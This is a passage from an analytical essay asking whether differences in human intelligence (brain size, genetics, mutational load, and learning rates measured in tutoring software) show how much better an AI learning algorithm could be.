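Here N is the number of parameters, and A and α are constants that researchers find by training networks of different sizes. If α is 0.08, a typical value for language models, doubling N lowers the error by only about 5 per cent. People with an IQ of 130 have brains about 5 per cent larger than average, which would lower the error by 0.4 per cent. A brain two SDs above average in volume is 47 per cent larger than one two SDs below, but its error would be only 3 per cent lower.

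On this reckoning, people should be almost indistinguishable in ability. Yet people three SDs above average seem to produce a very large share of intellectual advances, while people three SDs below it struggle with quite simple intellectual tasks. (The weak correlation between volume and IQ is no part of the puzzle, since it is roughly what scaling laws would lead one to expect. The puzzle is where the rest of the variation comes from.)

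The choice of test tasks may exaggerate the differences, but the essay also considers whether brains of the same size differ in how well they work. Harmful mutations, for example, might make nerve signals noisier. Noise would do little damage to tasks that the brain finishes in one quick pass, such as recognising an object, but much more to a long chain of reasoning, where every step depends on the one before. Noise might also explain why people with higher IQs tend to react faster, because a brain with noisy signals has to gather them for longer to identify reliably what it has seen.

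People might also differ in the basic design of their brains, so that some have a better value of α than others. The essay argues that this is unlikely because differences that large should show up on brain scans and sort people into distinct types, whereas ability varies smoothly. But scanners could miss fine differences in connections, and these, like small differences in settings, could still produce a smooth spread of ability.

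The puzzle also depends on brains following scaling laws. The essay's main evidence that they do is that animal species with more neurons tend to be more intelligent, but this pattern has large exceptions. Koch reports an estimate of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex of the long-finned pilot whale, about twice the human number, and nobody has found that these whales have language or readily discernible powers of abstraction. If neuron count can be such a poor guide to intelligence between species, the scaling law may explain little about two people whose brains differ by 5 per cent.

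### The estimate of a sixfold range

The model in which neuron count alone explains intelligence also gives a figure for the whole human range. tickybob applies it to the gap between the median person and the greatest genius one could expect in a population of 10 billion:

1. The number of neurons in the cortex has an SD of up to 17 per cent.
2. Brain volume, a stand-in for neuron count, accounts for at least 5 per cent of the variation in intelligence, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22.
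3. For neurons to account for all of the variation, their SD would have to be 1/√0.05, or 4.47, times as large. That gives an "effective neuron count" with an SD of 76 per cent.
4. The most extreme of 10 billion people should be about 6.5 SDs above average.
5. This person would have 1 + 0.76 × 6.5, or about 5.9, times the effective neurons of the median person.

The answer of about six times is surprisingly small, given the gap between an ordinary person and a world-historical genius. For an AI model, six times the parameters would require about 36 times the training computation. tickybob calls the calculation a toy model and invites criticism.

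The choice of 5 per cent for step 2 is meant to be conservative, but a lower share makes the final figure larger. With 15 per cent, the top of the range that tickybob quotes, and the same SD of 17 per cent, the genius has 3.9 times the effective neurons of the median person. If the SD is also lowered to 10 per cent, the figure falls to 2.7. If neuron count had no connection with intelligence, the model would give an infinite range. So the figure of six mostly reflects how little of the variation in intelligence neuron count explains, rather than how much better a genius's brain works. The model converts all the other variation into effective neurons.

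The model also fails at the bottom of the scale. With an SD of 76 per cent, anyone more than 1.3 SDs below average would have a negative number of effective neurons. On a normal curve, that is about 9 per cent of people, or everyone with an IQ below about 80. That failure makes the model's prediction for the top of the scale hard to trust.

Adding can produce negative neuron counts, but multiplying the effective count at each step up in ability avoids this. The genius is then about 29 steps (4.47 × 6.5) of 17 per cent above the median, which gives a factor of 1.17^29, or about 95. Adding gave a factor of six from the same inputs.

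In the comments on the estimate, a reader called niplav described the same choice in terms of biology. If the ingredients of intelligence add up, a brain that is weak in one can compensate with the others, but if they multiply, a serious failure in any one ruins the whole. The insulation of nerve fibres, the number of synapses per neuron and overall brain volume could combine in either way. A reader called tickybob replied that IQ scores follow a normal curve, as they would if the ingredients added up. But another reader pointed out that the curve comes from how test makers convert raw scores, so it doesn't show whether the ingredients add or multiply. A better argument from tickybob was that many genes appear to have small effects that add up. But niplav noted that effects that add up on the IQ scale could be multiplying some underlying quantity.

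Another reader, Raphael Roche, objected to counting neurons at all. A language model has the same number of artificial neurons before and after training, yet it starts with no ability and ends with a great deal. The number of neurons in a person also changes little after birth, and Roche thinks most of the difference between people lies in how their neurons connect.

### Equal volume and unequal hardware

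Roche's objection also applies to step 2. Two brains of the same volume can differ in their wiring, cells and signal speed, just as two computers of the same size can have very different chips.

Cox and colleagues measured how water diffuses along the brain's white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect distant regions. Water moves more consistently in one direction when the fibres are in good order. Their overall measure of this consistency had a correlation of only 0.09 with general ability, and the highest correlation for any single bundle was 0.11. The amount of visible damage in the white matter had a correlation of −0.11 with general ability. Once they took the other brain measures into account, the measure of fibre order did not improve the prediction of general ability.

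They also looked at particular regions. The strongest correlations, about 0.25, were for the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Parts of the frontal lobe and the insula, a fold of cortex beneath the surface, reached about 0.2. These are no higher than the correlation for the whole brain, so no single region appears to explain the differences in ability.

In older people, several structural brain measures together account for more of the variation in ability than brain size alone. *Beyond a bigger brain*, a study of 672 people aged about 73, found that such a set accounted for about 20 per cent, against about 12 per cent for size alone. In UK Biobank, a similar set accounted for 13.6 per cent among people over 63 but only 5.4 per cent among younger participants, for whom total brain volume alone accounted for at least as much. The increase with age suggests that these measures partly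 reflect how well a brain has aged, which does little to explain why one child learns faster than another.

Patterns of connection in the brain seem to predict intelligence better than brain volume does. Koch describes experiments in which each person's distinctive pattern of connections accounted for about 25 per cent of the variation in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, about twice the correlation for volume. But experience shapes connections throughout life, so the pattern may partly reflect what a person has already learned.

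Individual cells are harder to study, because researchers need living tissue. Natalia Goriounova and colleagues (2018) obtained it from patients whose surgeons had to remove some healthy cortex to reach diseased tissue below. Patients with higher IQs had neurons with longer and more complex dendrites, the branches that receive signals from other cells. Their neurons' electrical pulses also stayed fast during repeated firing. Dendrite length accounted for about a quarter of the variation in IQ, more than three times as much as brain volume does in UK Biobank. But that comparison included only about two dozen patients, and a correlation of 0.5 in 25 people is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.13 to 0.75. Early results for brain volume were also high, and fell by about half as the samples grew.

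If these cell findings hold up, they will count against step 2, because the brains of able people would have better parts. They would also weaken the case for better learning algorithms. Longer dendrites have room for more synapses, and faster pulses carry more information per second, but a machine could match both advantages with more or faster chips. Reducing signal noise would help a machine even less, since digital computers already make very few errors of that kind.

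Wiring is harder to classify as hardware or algorithm. In a brain it counts as hardware, but an AI developer can change which parts of a network connect to which and run the new design on the same chips at the same cost. If the best human brains are better because of their pattern of connections, a machine could gain the same advantage from a better algorithm.

The clearest example of a difference in learning algorithm would be a difference in how synapses change with experience. Lee and Morris mention fine-tuning this process as one way genes might raise intelligence without enlarging the brain. Measuring brain volume or mapping the brain's fibres cannot show whether the process differs between people.

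## Genetic differences and the possibility that variation is mostly damage

Genetics offers another way to study why brains of similar size differ in ability. If able people carry variants that improve the brain's learning rules, then a typical brain has room for improvement. But able people may instead have the same basic brain as everyone else, with less damage because they carry fewer harmful mutations. The gap between them and other people would then show how much damage reduces ability rather than how much a better algorithm could increase it.

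### Broken machines and better designs

Katja Grace (2015) set out this objection for AI Impacts in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*. She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look much the same, though some reach a few hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. A slow car with a broken fuel tank already contains almost all the design work of a fast one. In her example, repairing it takes an afternoon of tinkering, while building a first car up to the same speed takes two centuries. An amateur engineer whose own car is slower than any of them would therefore be wrong to conclude, from how alike the cars are, that the step from crawling to rocketing is small. In her view, the smartest humans may likewise be "better instantiations of the same design".

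Grace was arguing against the idea that AI will progress quickly from the level of the slowest humans to that of the smartest, but her objection also applies to steps 4 and 5 of the argument from human differences. As AI Impacts writes elsewhere, breaking a random piece of a machine often makes it worse, but that doesn't mean adding a random piece would make it better. Grace's extreme example is a dead person's brain, which can closely resemble a living one. A commenter replied that a dead brain lacks electrical activity, the most important feature. Grace agreed, and said her point was that brains with similar structures can differ in important ways.

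Another part of the objection is evolutionary. New harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection removes them slowly, so people would differ in ability no matter how hard it was to design a better brain.

### How mutation and selection produce a spread

Biologists call the outcome of these two processes *mutation-selection balance*, and the stock of slightly harmful variants that a person carries is their *mutational load*. A small example with invented numbers shows how the balance works:

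1. Each child has, on average, one harmful variant that neither parent had.
2. Each harmful variant lowers a person's expected number of children by 1 per cent.
3. Each one also costs 1.5 IQ points.

Suppose that the population starts with no harmful variants at all. At first selection has almost nothing to remove, so the average load grows by about one per generation. After 100 generations it has reached 63. Once it reaches 100, selection removes 1 per cent of 100, or one variant per person, in each generation, and mutation adds one. The load then stays where it is:

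average load = new variants per child / loss of children per variant = 1 / 0.01 = 100

People carry different numbers of these variants, with an average of 100. When many rare variants are distributed independently, the SD of the number people carry is about the square root of the average, so here it is about 10. At 1.5 points each, 10 variants make 15 points, the usual SD of IQ. These differences alone would produce the whole normal spread of IQ, without anyone having a better design than anyone else. If selection were half as strong, the average load would be 200 and the SD of IQ would be 21 points.

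The calculation does not depend on how hard it would be to improve the brain, so AI Impacts thinks that human variation is only weak evidence about that difficulty. Grace adds that the variation can be informative only to the extent that mutations might have failed to produce it. If there is a 50 per cent chance that mutations alone would make people differ this much, then seeing that people do differ can at most double the odds that brains are easy to improve.

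Grace and AI Impacts each allow an exception. Grace says that the spread would be informative if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to how hard it is to design a slightly better brain. AI Impacts says that a rapid rise in human intelligence through new features of brain architecture would suggest that such features are not too hard to find.

### Hsu's calculation

Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, used very similar arithmetic to reach a much more optimistic conclusion. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014), he argues that genetic variants already present in the human population could combine to produce a person "far beyond anything yet seen in human history". He assumes that about 10,000 variants affect intelligence, that each has a small effect, and that the effects add up.

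The figure of 10,000 came from comparing the DNA of several thousand people in pairs. Pairs who were one SD further apart in ability differed at about 40 more places. Hsu assumes that differences at N places affect ability, and that the rarer version at each place lowers ability and has a frequency of p. The number of harmful versions that people carry then has an SD of about √(pN). Setting this equal to 40 gives pN = 1,600, so N is between 8,000 and 16,000 if p is between 0.1 and 0.2.

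Random fluctuations in this measurement amounted to 50 to 100 places, more than the 40 that Hsu was trying to detect, so he concludes only that N is probably not much larger than 10,000. Studies of height suggest that the true number for a trait of this kind could be higher. *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals reveals convergence between rare and common genetic associations* (2026) cites 12,111 common variants linked to height, and these account for only about half of the genetic contribution.

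The distance from an average person to a person with no harmful versions follows from these assumptions. The average person carries pN of them, and the exact SD is √(pN(1 − p)), so a person with none is

pN / √(pN(1 − p)) = √(pN / (1 − p))

SDs above average. With N at 10,000, the answer depends heavily on how common the harmful versions are.

| Frequency of each harmful version | Average number carried | SD of the number | IQ points lost to each | Person with none, in SDs above average |
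|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 50 | 0.3 | 100 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 40 | 0.4 | 50 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 30 | 0.5 | 33 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 3.2 |

Hsu's well-known answer is 100 SDs. In Nautilus's *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming* (2014), he converts this into more than 1,000 IQ points. But he gets 100 by leaving frequency out of the calculation for simplicity, and the figure is right only if harmful versions are as common as good ones. With his own frequencies of 10 to 20 per cent, the answer is 33 to 50 SDs. He also gives an example in which an average person carries 1,000 harmful versions and a person 3 SDs above average carries 900, which leaves about 30 SDs for someone with none. (These figures count each place once. Everyone has two copies of most genes, and counting both would raise the answers by a factor of about 1.4.)

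Even 30 SDs is far beyond John von Neumann, whom Hsu puts at perhaps 6. The 100-point IQ gain in Davidson and Houlden's estimate would require removing only about 200 of the 1,000 harmful versions.

The row for a frequency of 1 per cent gives the same result as the example of mutation-selection balance. In both, the most able possible person is one who carries no damage. Hsu's calculation and the harmful-mutation objection could therefore both be right. Hsu's enormous total could measure the distance between ordinary people and an undamaged copy of the ordinary human brain.

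### Whether effects would keep adding up

Hsu has a good reason to expect the differences between living people to be roughly additive. If two harmful variants interact, the interaction matters only in people who carry both, and when each has a frequency of 10 per cent, that is only about 1 per cent of people. But Hsu points out that these differences can be roughly additive even when the underlying genetics is far from additive. A variant's measured effect is its average effect in people who carry hundreds of others, and the effect may be smaller in a person who carries none of the others.

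If removing each harmful version raised ability by 0.3 per cent less than removing the one before, removing all 1,000 would raise it by 11 SDs instead of 33. Removing the hundredth would still add about three quarters as much as removing the first, so researchers might easily miss this decline when studying living people.

Hsu's best evidence that gains can continue comes from breeding. In one experiment, breeders have selected maize for high or low oil content for more than 100 generations. The two strains now differ by 32 times the original SD, and the high-oil line shows no sign of levelling off. Domestic hens lay almost one egg a day, compared with about one a month for wild chickens. These results count against any general rule that traits stop responding to selection a few SDs from the average. But the 32 SDs are the gap between the high and low strains, so neither has necessarily moved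 that far from the starting point. Breeders can also push a trait to a point where it harms the rest of the plant or animal too much for natural selection to have favoured it.

Some variants that raise human intelligence probably also have drawbacks. *Disorder-Specific Genetic Effects Drive the Associations Between Psychopathology and Cognitive Functioning* compared siblings and found that those with more of the common variants linked to autism tended to have slightly higher cognitive ability at 16. An autism score one SD higher went with cognitive ability about 0.1 SD higher, or 1.4 IQ points. Autism was the only disorder whose link with ability between siblings remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. If the finding holds up, the genome with the highest predicted intelligence would also carry a higher risk of autism, and the versions of those variants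 that predict lower intelligence should not be counted as damage.

Hsu's total also treats all the variance in IQ as genetic. If genes account for 60 per cent of the variance, the genetic SD is √0.6, or 0.77, times the full SD, and the total falls from 33 SDs to about 26. Hsu concedes in Nautilus that IQ may have no meaning at such extremes.

### What genetic scores predict

Researchers can now test part of this picture by giving each person a genetic score that adds up the small effects of many common variants. Lin and Plomin (2025), in *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'*, followed 10,000 white British children from infancy. The score accounted for almost none of the variation in cognitive ability in infancy but 12 per cent by early adulthood. It accounted for 15 per cent of the variation in a measure of what the tests at different ages had in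 common.

Explaining 12 per cent of the variance in IQ corresponds to a correlation of 0.35, so a person one SD higher on the genetic score should have an IQ about 5 points higher. The score is useful for research but leaves most of the difference between any two people unexplained. Children with higher genetic scores also improved faster on the tests as they grew up. This improvement is closer to a measure of learning rate than a single test result is, but it also depends on schooling and on what a child chooses to read.

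*Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study so far. It used scores from a short reasoning test in UK Biobank, and estimated scores for people who had not taken the test using 82 other pieces of information. With a second set of studies added, the analysis covered 490,700 people and found 620 separate common variants linked to intelligence. All common variants together accounted for 16 to 23 per cent of the variation, depending on which scores the researchers used. Studies of twins and siblings put the total genetic contribution at 60 to 80 per cent.

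Part of that gap comes from the test, which has only 13 or 14 questions. When people take it twice, their two scores correlate at only about 0.6, and this random error hides genetic effects. Other methods also give higher figures. In *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development in British birth cohorts*, Malawsky, Koko and colleagues (2026) estimated from the DNA of about 6,500 children that genes accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in IQ at age 4 and 56 per cent at 16.

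A genetic score can predict IQ even if none of its variants affect the child's brain, because parents who pass on variants linked to long schooling may also own more books and live near better schools. Malawsky and colleagues separated the effects of children's own genes from these family influences in 4,968 families by comparing each child's score with both parents' scores. Chance decides which of the parents' variants a child inherits, so any effect of the child's score that remains after accounting for the parents' scores should come from the child's own genes. This correction made the effects much smaller. The IQ difference associated with one SD of the score for years of schooling fell by about 3 points, and the difference associated with one SD of the part of that score related to cognitive ability fell by about 2 points. For the rest of the score, which reflects influences such as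 personality and family circumstances, they detected no effect of the child's own genes on IQ. Results for academic performance were similar.

Common variants still seem to affect intelligence directly, even if the scores that researchers build from them also pick up a good deal else. Van den Berg and colleagues also compared children with their parents, and estimated that the direct effects of common variants accounted for 21 per cent of the variation, against 23 per cent in the whole population. Their study had fewer than 5,000 families, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 to 39 per cent, though an earlier and more precise estimate was 19 per cent.

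Direct genetic effects may still work through the environment. Average IQ test performance rose by as much as 2 SDs in some cases over about a century, far too fast for genetic change to explain. James Flynn, for whom this rise is named, thought genes dominate differences within a generation partly because genes become linked to powerful environmental influences. A child with a slight genetic advantage in reading may read more, enter a better class and end up far ahead. In a sibling comparison, the whole gain would count as a direct genetic effect, although much of it came from extra practice with an ordinary learning algorithm. So even perfect genetic prediction would not establish step 3.

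### How much of the variation is damage

The clearest evidence of damage comes from rare variants that disable a gene or alter the protein it makes. Van den Berg and colleagues found 26 genes in which such variants affected reasoning scores, 14 of which were already known causes of developmental disorders. In all 26, the damaging variants lowered scores, typically by 0.25 to 1 SD, while a common variant usually shifts scores by less than 0.1 SD. The method could also have detected genes in which damage raised scores. Finding none is what one would expect from Grace's rocket car analogy.

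But few people carry these variants. The study found only about 2,000 carriers of variants in any of the 26 genes among more than 400,000 people. Malawsky and colleagues cite an estimate that rare variants in all protein-coding genes account for about 1 per cent of the variation in adult cognitive performance. In their own data, rare variants had the strongest effect in young children with low scores. At age 4, the effect of the most damaging type was 3.9 times as large near the bottom of the IQ range as near the top, but this difference had disappeared by age 16. The effects of common variants, by contrast, grew with age, mainly in the upper half of the range. Serious damage of this kind therefore seems to explain little of the gap between an average teenager and an outstanding one.

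Common variants fit the harmful-mutation account badly. A particular letter of DNA changes by mutation only about once in 100 million times that a parent passes it on. If the changed version reduced a person's number of children by 1 per cent, its frequency at balance would be

10^(−8) / 0.01 = 10^(−6)

or one in a million. The versions in Hsu's calculation are at least 100,000 times more common. Selection must barely act against them, or they must have benefits that offset their cost to intelligence. They may be harmless differences in settings, or compromises between intelligence and something else.

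Rare variants outside the protein-coding genes could account for much of the genetic contribution that researchers have not yet traced to particular variants, and many of these rare variants might be slightly harmful. In *The evolution of human intelligence and the coefficient of additive genetic variance* (2007), Miller and Penke cite as indirect evidence that children of closely related parents tend to have lower IQs. Such children are more likely to inherit the same harmful variant from both parents, with no working copy to make up for it, so harmful mutations probably help to maintain differences in intelligence.

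Miller and Penke set out to measure the genetic variation in brain size on a scale that allows comparison with other organs:

100 × (SD / average) × √(share of variation due to genes)

One analysis of 19 brain-scanning studies put the SD of brain volume at 8.2 per cent of the average and the genetic share of the variance at 0.89, which gives a genetic SD of about 7.8 per cent of the average. The analysis found no other organ volume with a lower figure. It was about 10 per cent for the lungs, 25 for the thyroid gland and 27 for the heart's left ventricle. Traits that depend on many genes, and for which selection keeps favouring higher values, usually have high figures, because mutations can harm them in many ways. The low figure for the brain suggests that selection has worked against both small and large brains, perhaps because a large head makes birth dangerous.

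This result is surprising if intelligence varies mainly because of mutations and selection has long favoured higher intelligence. Miller and Penke conclude that brain size is probably a poor guide to the genetics of intelligence, and that only a small and unusual group of variants may affect both. They note that illness and lack of sleep quickly impair intelligence while hardly changing brain size. Harmful mutations could likewise make brain tissue work less well without reducing the amount of it. Nobody can calculate the equivalent figure for intelligence, because IQ has no true zero.

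### An undamaged brain and a better one

Mutational load may explain why people differ from one another, but in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander doubts that it explains why AI programs have often taken decades to cross the human range. The difference between an average person and Einstein ought to be vastly smaller than the difference between a mouse and an average person, so programs that reach the human range should pass through it quickly.

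Alexander then suggests a revised version of the theory. On a scale for all animals, mice might score 10, chimpanzees 20 and Einstein 200. Damage could then leave an average person at 100 and a severely impaired one at 50, still far above any chimpanzee. The human range would be wide because an intact human brain is so far above other animals' brains that damage can greatly reduce its ability without bringing it down to their level. Alexander finds this shocking but cannot think of a better explanation. He cites Hsu's 100 SDs as a hint that evolution might be able to produce such large differences.

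Alexander argues that if evolution did raise intelligence that far in a short time, then intelligence must be easy to scale up once the basic design exists, as a hydrogen bomb is easy to enlarge by adding more hydrogen. This would make far more capable machines easier to build, but it favours more hardware over a better algorithm. A mouse has about 75 million neurons and a person about 85 billion, so much of the difference that evolution produced between them is in the number of neurons.

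If differences in IQ are mostly damage, the gap between the most able people and an undamaged brain depends on how many harmful variants people carry. Suppose people carry about 100 mild ones on average, as in the example of mutation-selection balance. The most able person out of 10 billion would be about 6.5 SDs above average but would still carry about 35 of them, and so would be some 50 IQ points below an undamaged brain. If the same spread came from an average of ten serious variants per person, each lowering IQ by 4.7 points, about one person in 22,000 would have none, and the best living brains would already have reached the limit of the design.

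Genetic studies suggest many small effects rather than a few large ones. So even if most variation is damage, the best living learners probably fall well short of what the human design allows, although the objection is often read as implying otherwise. But an undamaged brain would still run the ordinary human learning algorithm, and no combination of existing variants can show how much better a different algorithm would be.

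The gap between damaged and undamaged brains would help an AI developer only if the AI system had similar faults. A commenter suggested to Grace that computers might quickly become better versions of the same design. She replied that it would be strange for engineers who had put great effort into AI to have a good design but only broken copies of it. Common variants are more promising. Some may be settings that evolution kept at a compromise, perhaps because a better setting for learning made birth more dangerous or raised the risk of a disorder. If so, a machine could use the better setting without those risks. Nobody yet knows how many of the 620 variants are of this kind, or whether any of them changes the learning algorithm itself.

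## How fast students learn in tutoring software

Genetic scores predict test results, but a test result depends on both what people already know and how fast they learn. Tutoring software records every attempt a student makes at every skill, so researchers can estimate the two separately. The largest study of this kind found that students differ widely in initial knowledge but very little in learning rate. If that is right, much of the gap between good and poor students comes from what they had learned before the study, which weakens step 1 of the argument from human differences.

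### A starting point and a slope

*An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1.3 million answers from 6,946 students. The 27 datasets covered mathematics, science and language courses, from late elementary school to college. Students usually heard a lecture or read a text before practising in software that pointed out errors immediately, gave hints on request and showed the correct answer if necessary.

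Each course consisted of many small skills, which the researchers call *knowledge components*. A student can work out 2 × 8 − 30 from left to right, but 30 − 2 × 8 also requires knowing that multiplication comes first, so the two problems can involve different components. Every chance to use a component counts as one practice opportunity.

The model does not work directly with p, the probability of a correct answer. It uses the log-odds:

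log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds are 0 at 50 per cent accuracy, 0.62 at 65 per cent and 1.39 at 80 per cent. For each student and component, the model is a straight line:

log-odds of a correct answer = starting point + slope × number of earlier opportunities

The starting point and the slope each combine an average for the whole dataset, an adjustment for the student and an adjustment for the component. The student's adjustment to the starting point measures initial knowledge, and the student's adjustment to the slope measures learning rate.

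Accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains in percentage points shrink as students approach it. With a slope of 0.09, a student at 50 per cent gains 2.2 points from the next opportunity and a student at 90 per cent gains 0.8, but the model assigns both the same learning rate. This convention is reasonable, but someone who measured in percentage points would call the weaker student the faster learner.

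Even after a lecture or reading, a typical student began practice at about 65 per cent accuracy, and the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 0.09 with each practice opportunity. Koedinger and colleagues defined mastery as 80 per cent accuracy, and reaching it took a median of about seven opportunities. They then compared students at different percentiles.

| Percentile | Initial accuracy | Opportunities needed, by initial knowledge | Opportunities needed, by learning rate |
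|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 55% | 13.1 | 7.9 |
| 50th | 66% | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| 75th | 75% | 3.7 | 6.9 |

The third column is calculated as if every student had the average learning rate, and the fourth as if every student had the average initial knowledge. A student at the lower quartile of initial knowledge needs 3.6 times as much practice as one at the upper quartile, while a student at the lower quartile of learning rate needs only one more practice opportunity than one at the upper quartile.

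The model can detect differences in learning rate, as it did among simulated students whom the researchers had designed to differ. It also found that some components are much faster to learn than others. The *interquartile range* of learning rates (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) was 0.132 log-odds for components and 0.018 for students. The range for students was wider in language courses (0.045) than in mathematics (0.017) or science (0.008). Giving each student a separate learning rate improved the model in 21 of the 27 datasets by one statistical criterion and in 15 by a stricter one, so students do differ in learning rate in many courses, though apparently not by much.

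Koedinger and colleagues suggest that students differ in initial knowledge because of earlier experience, such as talking about fractions with a parent while making pancakes. This is fairly easy to believe given their figures. The gap between 55 and 75 per cent is 0.9 log-odds, and since students gain 0.09 per opportunity, only ten earlier encounters with each skill would produce it.

Koedinger and his colleagues also conclude, much more boldly, that anyone who puts in the practice under good learning conditions will master advanced calculus. In Carnegie Mellon University's *The myth of the fast learner*, Koedinger tells students that they will make "just as much progress as anyone else" if they persist. The study followed only students who had met the entry requirements for their courses, so it provides no direct evidence about people who never meet them.

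The software made practice problems and feedback much more equal than they are in ordinary classrooms. But the model counts practice opportunities, not the time spent on each. A student who takes twice as long over a problem, or reads three hints where another reads none, gets the same estimated learning rate if accuracy rises equally. The estimates could therefore omit some real differences in learning speed.

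### Repeating the result

In *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024) applied the same model to data from 15,570 American students who used the tutoring program MATHia in the 2022–2023 school year. All three worked for Carnegie Learning, which makes MATHia. The data covered six mathematics topics, mostly about area and the properties of shapes.

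These students learned faster than Koedinger's, with average slopes between 0.16 and 0.48 log-odds per opportunity. The interquartile range of learning rate was between 0.006 and 0.118, depending on the topic. The largest range is more than six times Koedinger's median, but the average slope in that topic was 0.45, so a student at the upper quartile learned only about 1.3 times as fast as one at the lower quartile. In the topic where students' learning rates were most similar, the ratio was 1.04. Initial knowledge again varied widely.

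Simpson and colleagues caution that the model is new and that it estimated the average starting point poorly in several topics. They also plan to study parts of MATHia in which every student gets the same number of practice opportunities, where they expect to find larger differences in learning rate. In most tutoring software, the amount of practice depends partly on how well a student is doing, which may affect the result.

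*Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* (2025) used this model to test whether poor preparation slows students' learning in a general chemistry course. The middle half of the students started between 54 and 69 per cent accuracy, and their learning curves were nearly parallel, so less prepared students improved about as fast as better prepared ones.

The chemistry and MATHia results show that the pattern extends to new students and another subject. But all three studies use the same model on the same kind of data, so any flaw in the method could affect all of them.

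### Learning without awareness

*Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* (Han, Thompson and Reber, 2025) also found little variation in learning rate, using a very different kind of experiment. It studied *implicit learning*, in which people improve through experience without being aware of what they have learned.

Participants watched circles move down a screen towards four targets and pressed the matching key as each circle arrived. The circles mostly followed a repeating sequence of 12 positions, but nobody told the participants this. The program sped up or slowed down to keep each person's accuracy near 80 per cent. At the end, the researchers compared accuracy on the practised sequence with accuracy on new ones:

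implicit learning = % correct on the practised sequence − % correct on new sequences

They then gave each person another sequence and measured learning again from the beginning. People did this 2 to 12 times, depending on the experiment. A person with better implicit learning ability should have consistently done better than others. In all four experiments, the participants as a group clearly learned the sequences, but those who learned more on one occasion did no better than others on the next.

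People did differ consistently in how fast they could play, and in the fourth experiment they showed the usual differences in working memory and processing speed. None of these measures correlated with implicit learning. Han and colleagues suggest that practice reorganises the brain at about the same rate in everyone.

Earlier studies found links between implicit learning and other abilities. But in many implicit learning tasks, some participants consciously work out the pattern, and people with good working memories are probably better at that. In this task, memorising the sequence beforehand does not help, because the circles move too fast for conscious recall.

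Noise could also explain the absence of stable differences. The learning score is the difference between two accuracies, so it contains the random errors of both. If those errors are large enough, people who learn faster will not reliably rank higher. Repeating the measurement up to 12 times makes this less likely, though small differences could still go unnoticed.

This is one of the few experiments relevant to the argument from human differences that come close to measuring the learning rules themselves. Its result fits Yudkowsky's view that people share one basic algorithm, and also suggests that even the settings for this kind of learning vary little. Differences in working memory could still make some people much faster at learning things they have to understand, such as algebra.

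### Whether the starting point is prior knowledge

The main objection to Koedinger's interpretation is based on that possibility. In *Critique of Paper*, Skycak accepts that students' slopes may be fairly similar but disputes what the starting points measure. Students reach their first practice problem after a lesson, so their accuracy on it reflects both what they already knew and what they learned during the lesson.

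Two students might start a lesson knowing nothing about the topic. One follows it closely and starts practice at 75 per cent, while the other picks up less and starts at 55 per cent. The first needs three or four problems to reach 80 per cent, and the second needs 13. Most people would call the first student the faster learner, but the model gives the two nearly equal slopes of 0.08 and 0.09. It counts everything the first student learned in the lesson as initial knowledge.

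The objection is logically sound, because practice data alone cannot separate what students already knew from what they learned in the lesson. Researchers would need to test students just before and just after the lesson. Skycak's evidence that lessons matter comes largely from his own teaching. He describes students who had all worked through the same curriculum and mastered the same prerequisites. When he taught them that a derivative is the slope of a tangent line, some understood at once, some needed an animation, and others kept forgetting the connection even after seeing one.

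He also cites laboratory research by McDaniel and colleagues (2014), who asked people to learn a mathematical relationship from examples. People with greater working memory capacity learned faster and were more likely to find the underlying rule than to memorise the examples. Because the task was artificial, prior knowledge is unlikely to explain why some people learned faster.

A reader suggested to Skycak that students may learn up to six times less from reading and videos than from practice questions. Skycak agreed that most learning comes from solving problems, and said that very few people learn a great deal from an explanation. He also accepts that students often start high only because someone has taught them the material before. These concessions make it less likely that lessons explain most of the spread among ordinary students, so his objection is strongest for exceptional ones.

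Skycak also suggests that good software may hide fast learners by dividing the material into very small steps. A student who could learn five steps at once still has to go through them one at a time, and the model measures only the improvement within each step. Koedinger and colleagues repeated their analysis with less precise definitions of the skills and found even smaller differences between students, but this only regrouped the answers of students who had still worked through finely divided lessons.

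Some people on both sides have a professional interest in the question. Skycak taught with an individualised mathematics program that he calls "our system" and reports its users' exam results, so he probably has a commercial interest in software that adapts to different learning speeds. Ran Liu, one of Koedinger's co-authors, is chief AI scientist at Amira Learning, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Makers of tutoring software benefit from the message that anyone can learn with enough good practice.

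### Unequal amounts of practice

In *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) question how the slopes were estimated. They obtained 26 of the 27 datasets, ran the same model and got almost the same results. They then changed which attempts the model used.

Students in these datasets practised each skill anywhere from a few times to more than 300. Many programs move students on once they have mastered a skill, so slower learners have longer practice records. Long records also contain most of the data. In one college course, the 16 per cent of records with more than ten attempts contained 80 per cent of all the answers.

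Record length matters because people usually improve quickly at first and then more slowly, while the model fits a straight line. A study of Chinese school music classes, *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education*, provides suitable numbers. Average accuracy on a given pitch rose from 65.6 per cent on the first attempt to 70.4 per cent on the fifth, but had reached only 72.7 per cent by the thirtieth. A line from the first attempt to the fifth rises by 0.055 log-odds per attempt, and a line from the first to the thirtieth by 0.012. The same pattern of learning therefore gives a slope almost five times as steep in the shorter record. (Fewer students contributed to the later attempts, which may also have affected the curve.)

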